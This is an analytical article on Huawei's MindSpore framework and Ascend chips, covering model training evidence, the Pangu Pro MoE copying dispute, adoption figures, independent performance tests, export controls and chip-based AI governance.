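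TeleChat3-105B would be a stronger example if it were certain that MindSpore was used to train it. China Telecom's AI institute trained this mixture-of-experts language model, which uses about 4.7 billion of its 105 billion parameters per token, on Ascend chips. The MindSpore community lists the model's release among its joint projects for early 2026 and calls it the first open Chinese model of its kind built entirely on domestic technology. The community says GLM-Image was trained with MindSpore but doesn't say the same of TeleChat3. Given the collaboration, it is a reasonable guess that TeleChat3 was too, but MindSpore may have been used only for deployment or for a version of the model released for MindSpore users.

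### Huawei's move to PyTorch tools

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), by Huawei's Pangu team, describes a model with 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active per token. After small training experiments, the team used a simulator to estimate the speed of about 10,000 designs on Ascend 910B chips. The chosen design had 61 layers and 256 experts per layer, like DeepSeek-V3, but was slightly wider. The wider layers suited Ascend chips, which are better at arithmetic than at moving data. The simulator predicted that a training step would take 15.5 seconds; it took 17.2 in the real run, so the estimate was close enough for choosing between designs.

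The team trained the model with Megatron, Nvidia's library for large PyTorch models, and MindSpeed, Huawei's library for running such code on Ascend. It also turned on TaskQueue, a feature of torch_npu. MindSpeed alone does not show that the team used PyTorch, because MindSpore 2.6 included an adapter that runs MindSpeed code. But the three together suggest that it did, and the paper does not credit MindSpore with any part of the training.

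The team raised MFU from 18.9 per cent on about 4,000 chips to 30.0 per cent on about 6,000. The biggest gain came from reducing the time chips spent waiting for CPUs to send them work. Other gains came from recalculating or moving selected intermediate results, overlapping communication with computation, and fusing operators. By Huawei's figures, the finished model beat DeepSeek-R1, a leading open reasoning model from January 2025, on seven of 12 general and reasoning benchmarks, tied on two and lost on three. Pangu Ultra MoE is therefore much better evidence for Ascend than PanGu-α or PanGu-Σ, but it provides no evidence for MindSpore.

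The framework behind Huawei's newest models is harder to identify. TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026) reports that Huawei published code for every stage of training in September 2026, but describes the code only as designed for Ascend. NetEase's *openPangu首发昇腾950低精度训练，全面解锁国产算力潜力* (2026) covers openPangu-2.0-Pro, a 505-billion-parameter model, and refers to a "self-developed" training framework. That could mean MindSpore or Huawei's own code on top of PyTorch.

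The NetEase article is mainly about 8-bit training on the Ascend 950. Numbers with fewer bits take less memory and allow faster arithmetic, but small rounding errors can build up and ruin a long run. Huawei used an 8-bit format called MXFP8 for the largest matrix multiplications and kept more sensitive parts, such as attention and the router that assigns tokens to experts, at higher precision. Over a trillion tokens, the training error stayed within an average of 0.16 per cent of that of a 16-bit run, with no sudden jumps. On 1,024 chips, the 8-bit version was 24 per cent faster and reached an MFU of 51.0 per cent.

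The 30 and 51 per cent figures, about 18 months apart, come from different hardware and different models, so the gap between them doesn't measure Huawei's progress alone. Pangu Ultra MoE ran on about six times as many chips, in ordinary servers with slower links between them, while the newer model ran on a supernode. The models also differ in size and design, which affects how much communication they need.

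The peak speed used in the calculation may also differ. AI chips usually have twice the peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. If Huawei divided by the 8-bit peak, the 16-bit run, at 1/1.24 of the speed, would have used 41 per cent of the 8-bit peak, or 82 per cent of the 16-bit peak. That is implausibly high for a large mixture-of-experts model, so Huawei more likely divided by the 16-bit peak or some blend of the two. If it used the 16-bit peak, the 16-bit run had an MFU of about 41 per cent, which is the better figure to compare with the earlier 30 per cent. The 8-bit run would then have used only about a quarter of the chip's 8-bit peak.

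### Did Pangu Pro MoE copy Qwen?

At the end of June 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a smaller model with 72 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. Within days, an unidentified group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building it from Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba. This would be technically possible, because a developer can copy the feed-forward blocks of an ordinary model into many experts and continue training. Huawei openly did this with its own PanGu-α to make PanGu-Σ.

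HonestAGI's *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each layer's four attention matrices. This gave a curve across the layers for each type of matrix. It normalised these curves and measured how closely they matched between models. Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927, which HonestAGI considered far too high for models with separate origins. It argued that the curves can identify a model's origin because they survive even long periods of further training.

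Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day. It said it had not built the model by further training another company's model, and had followed the licences of the open-source code it used. Some of the published code carried an Alibaba copyright notice, which is evidence that the lab reused Alibaba's code, as the licence allows, but not that it reused the weights of Alibaba's model.

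A serious weakness of the fingerprint is that it reduces millions of weights to one number, so very different matrices can look the same. Models with similar designs and training settings may also develop similar curves independently, and Pangu Pro MoE has the same number of layers as Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu developers replied on GitHub that the method gives a correlation of 0.87 for Baichuan2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B, which come from different companies. The score of 0.927 for Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B is higher, but judging how unusual it is would require scores for many pairs of unrelated models with matching designs.

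Soon afterward, someone who claimed to work on Pangu alleged in an anonymous essay that one team had passed off retrained Qwen models as its own, but offered no proof that outsiders could check. Early checkpoints from the training run would be much better evidence, since a model trained from scratch starts with random weights. For now, the correlation justifies suspicion but falls well short of proof. If the accusation were true, part of Pangu Pro MoE's pretraining would have been done on Alibaba's hardware, and the model would be weaker evidence of what Ascend can do.

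### DeepSeek on Ascend

DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind some of the most widely used open models, pretrained DeepSeek-V3 on Nvidia chips. Its models have since become a standard test for Huawei's Ascend chips, but running or retraining them on Ascend does not show that the chips could pretrain them.

MindSpore 2.6 added code for pretraining a model with DeepSeek-V3's design, for reinforcement learning and for inference. MindSpore's developers report that on a large cluster, communication between experts took up about 30 per cent of the time before optimisation. They increased speed by 6 per cent by overlapping some of this communication with the backward pass, by 5 per cent by interrupting the chips less often to check where tokens were going, and by 25 per cent by balancing the work between pipeline stages. These figures measure only speed. Showing that MindSpore can pretrain such a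 model would take a run that lasts for weeks, recovers from the inevitable chip failures and produces a model that scores well. PanGu-Σ's training run met a test of this kind, but with a much simpler design and a small fraction of the tokens that developers use now.

Post-training also needs gradients and an optimiser, so it strains memory and communication in many of the same ways, but it is shorter and starts from a model that already works. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Huawei and three Shenzhen research institutions post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. They updated all of its 1.6 trillion parameters, whereas methods that need less computing change only a small set. The article's source is a social media post by the Shenzhen government, which had an interest in the result. The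 article gives no test scores and doesn't name the framework, so it is evidence that Ascend can handle post-training at this scale, but not that the model improved or that MindSpore was used.

Inference is the easiest of the three to move to new chips, because it needs only the forward pass and a company can move just part of its traffic. Serving many users quickly and cheaply is still hard. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the Ascend version of DeepInfer, its production inference code, and said that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was already serving large numbers of users on Ascend 950 chips, NetEase reports. By DeepSeek's own figures, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds with inputs averaging about 98,000 tokens, probably because the system had already processed and stored most of each input. After that, each user received 138 tokens a second. An outside company with a choice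 of hardware is therefore relying on Ascend for a real service, using its own inference software.

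## Who uses MindSpore, and can it replace PyTorch and CUDA?

The published figures on MindSpore's use cover downloads, sign-ups and code changes, which are poor measures of how many people use it regularly. The figures below come from the project's own reports and Cui's December 2025 article.

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over 13 million | December 2025 | Downloads since release, in 156 countries and regions; one user can make many |
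| Over 54,000 | June 2026 | Everyone who has ever contributed |
| 356 | June 2026 | Organisations that have joined the community |
| 1,073 | June 2026 | Code changes accepted that month, up from 661 in May |
| 78 | First quarter of 2026 | Members of the six active special interest groups |

The 78 people are the best indication of who keeps the project going. Most of the 54,000 contributors have probably done very little. MindSpore (2026) reports about 131,800 pull requests (proposed code changes) since the project began, or 2.4 per contributor, and a small core must have written a large share of them.

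Growth also looks slow. Only two organisations joined between March and June 2026. The project had just over 52,000 contributors in both December and March, and more than 54,000 by the end of May. But it probably started counting more code repositories in April or May, which would have added contributors. Total pull requests jumped by 15,500 over those two months, then rose by only about 1,100 in June.

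Market share is even harder to measure, because frameworks are free and many developers use several. For *中国人工智能框架市场调研报告* (2023), the technology research firm Omdia surveyed 531 people in China during 2022, two thirds of them in companies. PyTorch and TensorFlow were used far more than MindSpore and Baidu's PaddlePaddle, which were about level. MindSpore was the best-known Chinese framework. Omdia set quotas by industry, so the sample doesn't mirror all Chinese developers. It lists the study among its commissioned research, though it says it worked independently. Chen's *The rise of China's AI framework* put MindSpore's share of the Chinese market at nearly 30 per cent in 2024. That could be a share of developers, projects or new deployments, and these could differ widely.

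Baidu released the code for PaddlePaddle, the older of the two Chinese frameworks, in 2016. Baidu claimed over 20 million developers in 2025, but that count included users of its ERNIE models, so it isn't comparable with any of MindSpore's figures. Omdia associated PaddlePaddle with ready-made tools such as PaddleOCR, which reads text in images, and MindSpore with large models and scientific computing.

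Many people first use MindSpore through courses or free computing. Besides the university courses, Huawei's Ascend community launched an online course in January 2026 with free cloud labs and a certificate. OpenI, a Chinese open-source community, offered students and researchers free computing over the following Spring Festival to reproduce published papers. The MindSpore project also reports that 103 students applied to work on its projects in a national summer programme and 22 finished. Developers who want to start from an existing model can find models adapted for Ascend on Modelers.cn, and the MindFormers library has MindSpore code for training and running large models. MindNLP imitates the interface of Hugging Face's Transformers library, so code written for PyTorch needs fewer changes. ModelArts, Huawei Cloud's development platform, rents out Ascend chips with the software installed.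 Modelers.cn and ModelArts also serve PyTorch users, so they bring people to Ascend more reliably than to MindSpore.

### Huawei's second route

Huawei is also trying to make PyTorch run well on Ascend. The torch_npu add-on registers Ascend with PyTorch as another type of device. When a program calls one of PyTorch's basic operators, torch_npu passes the call to the matching routine in CANN. A simple program may need little more than a new device name, but one that relies on Nvidia-specific code or on an operator that CANN lacks needs much more work.

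Huawei joined the PyTorch Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that oversees PyTorch, in October 2023. The foundation announced three more Chinese members in September 2026, in *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai*. Alibaba Cloud and the chip designer Cambricon each got a seat on the governing board and one on the technical council, while the financial technology company Ant Group joined at a lower tier. More than 250 Chinese organisations contribute to the foundation's projects. Cambricon's conference talk was about strengthening the parts of PyTorch that work with any maker's chip. As those parts improve, Chinese chip makers have less reason to maintain their own frameworks.

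Huawei promised in August 2025 to open CANN's source code, and *The ascend CANN completes open source and open access* (GMT8 Press, 2026) reported in February that it had done so. Outside developers can now fix faulty Ascend operators themselves instead of waiting for Huawei. PyTorch developers can also see much of the low-level code that MindSpore's engineers work with, which removes part of MindSpore's advantage.

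Huawei launched a community called Ascend for PyTorch at a developer conference in Beijing on 22 May 2026. According to MindSpore's developers, the event also featured HyperParallel and AKG, MindSpore's tool for fusing operators, as components for PyTorch and other frameworks. Users of LlamaFactory, a popular tool for fine-tuning language models, can turn on HyperParallel with one line of configuration. MindSpore's developers say HyperParallel trains models with hundreds of billions of parameters about 10 per cent faster than Megatron-type software and uses 5 to 10 per cent less memory.

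In June they released DVM, a compiler for both frameworks. Many compilers require the size of every tensor in advance. DVM produces compact instructions that a small interpreter on the chip runs, so it can combine operations even when tensor sizes change from step to step. They report that it sped up fine-tuning of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B by 7 to 21 per cent.

Huawei seems to be both reducing MindSpore to a set of components and finally getting its technology to developers who would never have switched frameworks. Developers can use HyperParallel, AKG and DVM without writing any MindSpore code, and Huawei trained its own Pangu Ultra MoE with PyTorch tools. Huawei earns its money from chips, so it probably cares more about the wider reach. But this is still a retreat for MindSpore as a framework, because a developer who can get its best features inside PyTorch has little reason to leave PyTorch.

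### Huawei's claims about Ascend

In September 2026 Zhu Zhaosheng, head of strategy and business development for Huawei's computing business, said that Ascend had passed a turning point. Cailian Press' *华为：昇腾已跨过生态拐点 有能力有机会构建AI新生态* (2026) reports that he cited the growth of CANN's open-source community, which had more than 5,200 monthly active users, more developers from outside Huawei than from within it, and over 30,000 new lines of code a day. He also said that companies and researchers had pretrained more than 40 language and multimodal models on Ascend, which he called the only Chinese platform that supports pretraining.

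The 5,200 figure is more informative than the 4 million Ascend developers Huawei claimed in February, which must include people with very little involvement. But a group with a majority by headcount may not write most of the code. Forty pretrained models could be a considerable achievement, depending on their size and quality, but Zhu's summary doesn't break the total down by framework, so we can't tell how many used MindSpore.

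People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) reports that Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, released a trillion-parameter model in June 2026 that was trained entirely on Chinese hardware. The article doesn't name the chip or the framework. The chips may have been Huawei's Ascend, since the head of Meituan's model team spoke of solving problems with "neural network processors", which is Huawei's term for them, but other makers use the term too.

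### What users found

The most detailed outside account of running models on Ascend is fairly critical. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes two services on a machine with 16 Ascend 910s. In the first, a DeepSeek model graded 20 language models' answers to questions about values and safety, with tens of thousands of prompts for each model. In the second, a DeepSeek model with an added image component answered exam questions about pictures. Both services used vLLM-Ascend, a version of the popular vLLM inference software that runs on CANN, and neither used MindSpore.

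Getting them to work took 12 patches to vLLM-Ascend. Some of the bugs appeared only when the first real request arrived, after an apparently normal start. A worse one appeared when Yu split the image model's layers between two groups of chips. The software merged streams of data that should have stayed separate and produced wrong output without reporting an error. Under sustained load, CANN's operators sometimes accessed invalid memory addresses, which crashed the process. Yu could not trace the cause and instead set up a monitor that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it after a failure.

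Yu also turned off several features meant to increase speed. Even then, the grading service worked best with only about four streams of requests at once. With six, each stream ran about five times slower.

Both services eventually worked, and the image model's scores matched or exceeded those from its original software. Yu concluded that the hardware is capable but that most of the cost is engineering work. The study covers one machine, one line of software versions and two models chosen to be difficult, with no matching run on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's own service on the newer Ascend 950 suggests that a company with excellent engineers can achieve much more. We can learn little about MindSpore from the patches, but it also uses CANN's operators, so it might have the same memory faults.

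Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TrainBridge*, looked at training. They took programs from a contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100s, and moved them to eight Ascend 910Cs, using PyTorch and torch_npu. These are the times for one program:

| Version | Training time |
|---|---|
| H100, compiled | 128 seconds |
| H100, not compiled | 338 seconds |
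| Ascend 910C, first version | 563 seconds |
| Ascend 910C, after TrainBridge | 257 seconds |

The 910C has about 76 per cent of the H100's peak speed, so based on peak speed alone, the Ascend run should have taken about 168 seconds. Compilation explains most of the difference. PyTorch's compiler made the H100 version 2.6 times faster, while Ascend's tools failed to compile the whole program. When neither version was compiled, Ascend took only 1.7 times as long as the H100.

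TrainBridge uses an AI coding agent to close this gap. The agent compares the GPU program before and after compilation to see which operations the compiler removed or combined. It looks for the same waste in the Ascend program and rewrites the program to remove it, then measures the new version to find the remaining delays. Across 27 contest programs, the average speedup was 1.95 times, and Ascend's training time fell from 4.0 to 2.0 times the H100's. On four other language and image tasks, the average speedup was 1.7 times, and the ratio fell from 2.8 to 1.5.

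The agent had at most 18 hours for each program, so part of CUDA's lead now seems fairly quick to reproduce. But the method needs a well-optimised GPU program to learn from, and Chen and colleagues tested it on at most eight chips. Their results also show why AKG and DVM could be useful to PyTorch users, since both combine operators in a way these first versions didn't. MindSpore's graph mode also does this, but Chen and colleagues didn't test it.

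Sun, Luo and colleagues (2025) compared PyTorch and MindSpore directly in *Deploying Atmospheric and Oceanic AI Models on Chinese Hardware and Framework*, moving weather and ocean models from PyTorch to MindSpore. Two of the seven authors, including the first, list Huawei as an employer, so the study isn't fully independent. The team had to redesign the ocean model AI-GOMS for a fixed graph, declare its input sizes in advance, and replace or write operators that MindSpore lacked, including some for Fourier transforms. They then trained it on 16 chips of each type.

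| Chip and framework | Seconds per epoch | Epochs needed | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, PyTorch | 5,400 | 75 | 112.5 |
| Nvidia A100, MindSpore | 5,500 | 75 | 114.6 |
| Ascend 910B, PyTorch | 5,580 | 75 | 116.3 |
| Ascend 910B, MindSpore | 5,400 | 70 | 105.0 |

MindSpore cut the total training time on Ascend by about 10 per cent, but each epoch was only 3 per cent faster. The rest of the saving came from needing five fewer epochs, which may be partly luck. On the A100, MindSpore was about 2 per cent slower than PyTorch. Ascend does much better in these tests than in TrainBridge's, partly because the A100 has only about a third of the H100's peak speed. The A100 runs may also have been slow, since Sun, Luo and colleagues cite 34 hours for the original training of AI-GOMS on 16 A100s, compared with 112 hours in their own test.

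A 3 per cent gain per epoch is little reason to redesign a model that already runs on Ascend through PyTorch. MindSpore makes more sense for new projects with no PyTorch code to convert. It is also less portable than PyTorch among Chinese chips. The same team trained AI-GOMS in PyTorch on accelerators from Sugon, another Chinese maker, but could not use MindSpore there. AI-GOMS includes a pretraining stage, so Zhu's claim that Ascend is the only Chinese platform for pretraining is too broad, though it may be closer to true for large language models.

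MLPerf, an industry benchmark with common rules, would allow a fairer comparison. Peng Cheng Laboratory and Peking University entered Ascend 910 systems in the 2021 training round. Huawei did not submit training results in 2025, and Zhu cited no MLPerf score in September 2026.

MindSpore can't replace CUDA because the two do different jobs. CANN is the part of Huawei's software that would have to replace it, and many of the remaining problems are in CANN.

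### Are export controls creating a rival?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the American controls a failure in May 2025 and argued that they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips. He has an interest in selling to China, but some Chinese observers agree about the effect. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology industry association, said that geopolitical uncertainty "is driving users toward Chinese chips" and that developers were turning to compatibility software for those chips, which eroded Nvidia's advantage (World Internet Conference, 2026). This effect is plausible because people who have to use Ascend find its bugs, and some write the missing operators.

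The research firm IDC estimates that Chinese companies supplied 1.65 million of the roughly 4 million AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, including about 812,000 from Huawei. Nvidia still had 55 per cent of the market (The Decoder, *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*).

Defenders of the controls reply that Huawei can't make enough good chips. Jeffrey Kessler, head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In December 2025 Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argued that Huawei was falling further behind Nvidia. IDC's count is four times Kessler's estimate, but the two may measure different things. Shipments can come from stock, including silicon that TSMC made and Huawei obtained through another company, and can include weaker cards meant only for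 inference. Even so, Kessler's figure is probably a bad guide to how many Ascend chips Chinese companies have.

Even Xiang conceded that Chinese chips lack CUDA's broad suitability for large models, and the tests by Yu and by Chen and colleagues support him.

The two sides are partly answering different questions, because the controls can strengthen Chinese software and still leave China with much less computing power. Once someone has fixed an Ascend operator, every Ascend owner can use the fix, whereas every extra chip needs factory capacity and scarce memory. The argument that the controls build up a rival should therefore get stronger with time. For the next few years, though, the chip shortage probably matters more, because better software gets more out of each chip but can't supply more chips. The controls have probably helped Ascend more than MindSpore, since many new Ascend users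 already have PyTorch code.

### Governing AI through its chip suppliers

Some proposals for governing AI depend on there being very few suppliers of advanced chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that large clusters are hard to hide, that governments can count chips and deny them to particular buyers, and that a handful of companies design and make nearly all advanced chips. Governments could, for example, require Nvidia and its few competitors to report large sales, build location checks into their chips, or refuse customers who ignore safety rules. These measures work only if a developer who is refused chips can't get adequate ones elsewhere.

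A separate Chinese stack would offer another supplier to a developer who loses access to Nvidia. Foreign customers can already rent Ascend 950 clusters, despite Washington's warning. For these developers, being able to run PyTorch programs on Ascend matters more than MindSpore. Losing Nvidia is a serious penalty if they have to rewrite everything in a new framework, but a smaller one if the same PyTorch program runs on Ascend at half the speed. Open software also makes monitoring harder, because a user could remove a usage check from CANN's published code. A reliable check would have to be in the chip itself or in firmware that users can't replace.

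How much this weakens the proposals depends on how many chips China can make. While its output is small, rules for Nvidia and a few others would still cover most of the world's AI computing. China's own chip supply is also concentrated, since Huawei is by far its largest AI chip supplier and depends heavily on SMIC to make its processors, so Beijing could impose similar rules on its own industry. Supplier-based governance would then need an agreement between two governments and a way for each to check that the other wasn't hiding production. That would be much harder to negotiate than rules for a few companies in the United States and allied countries.
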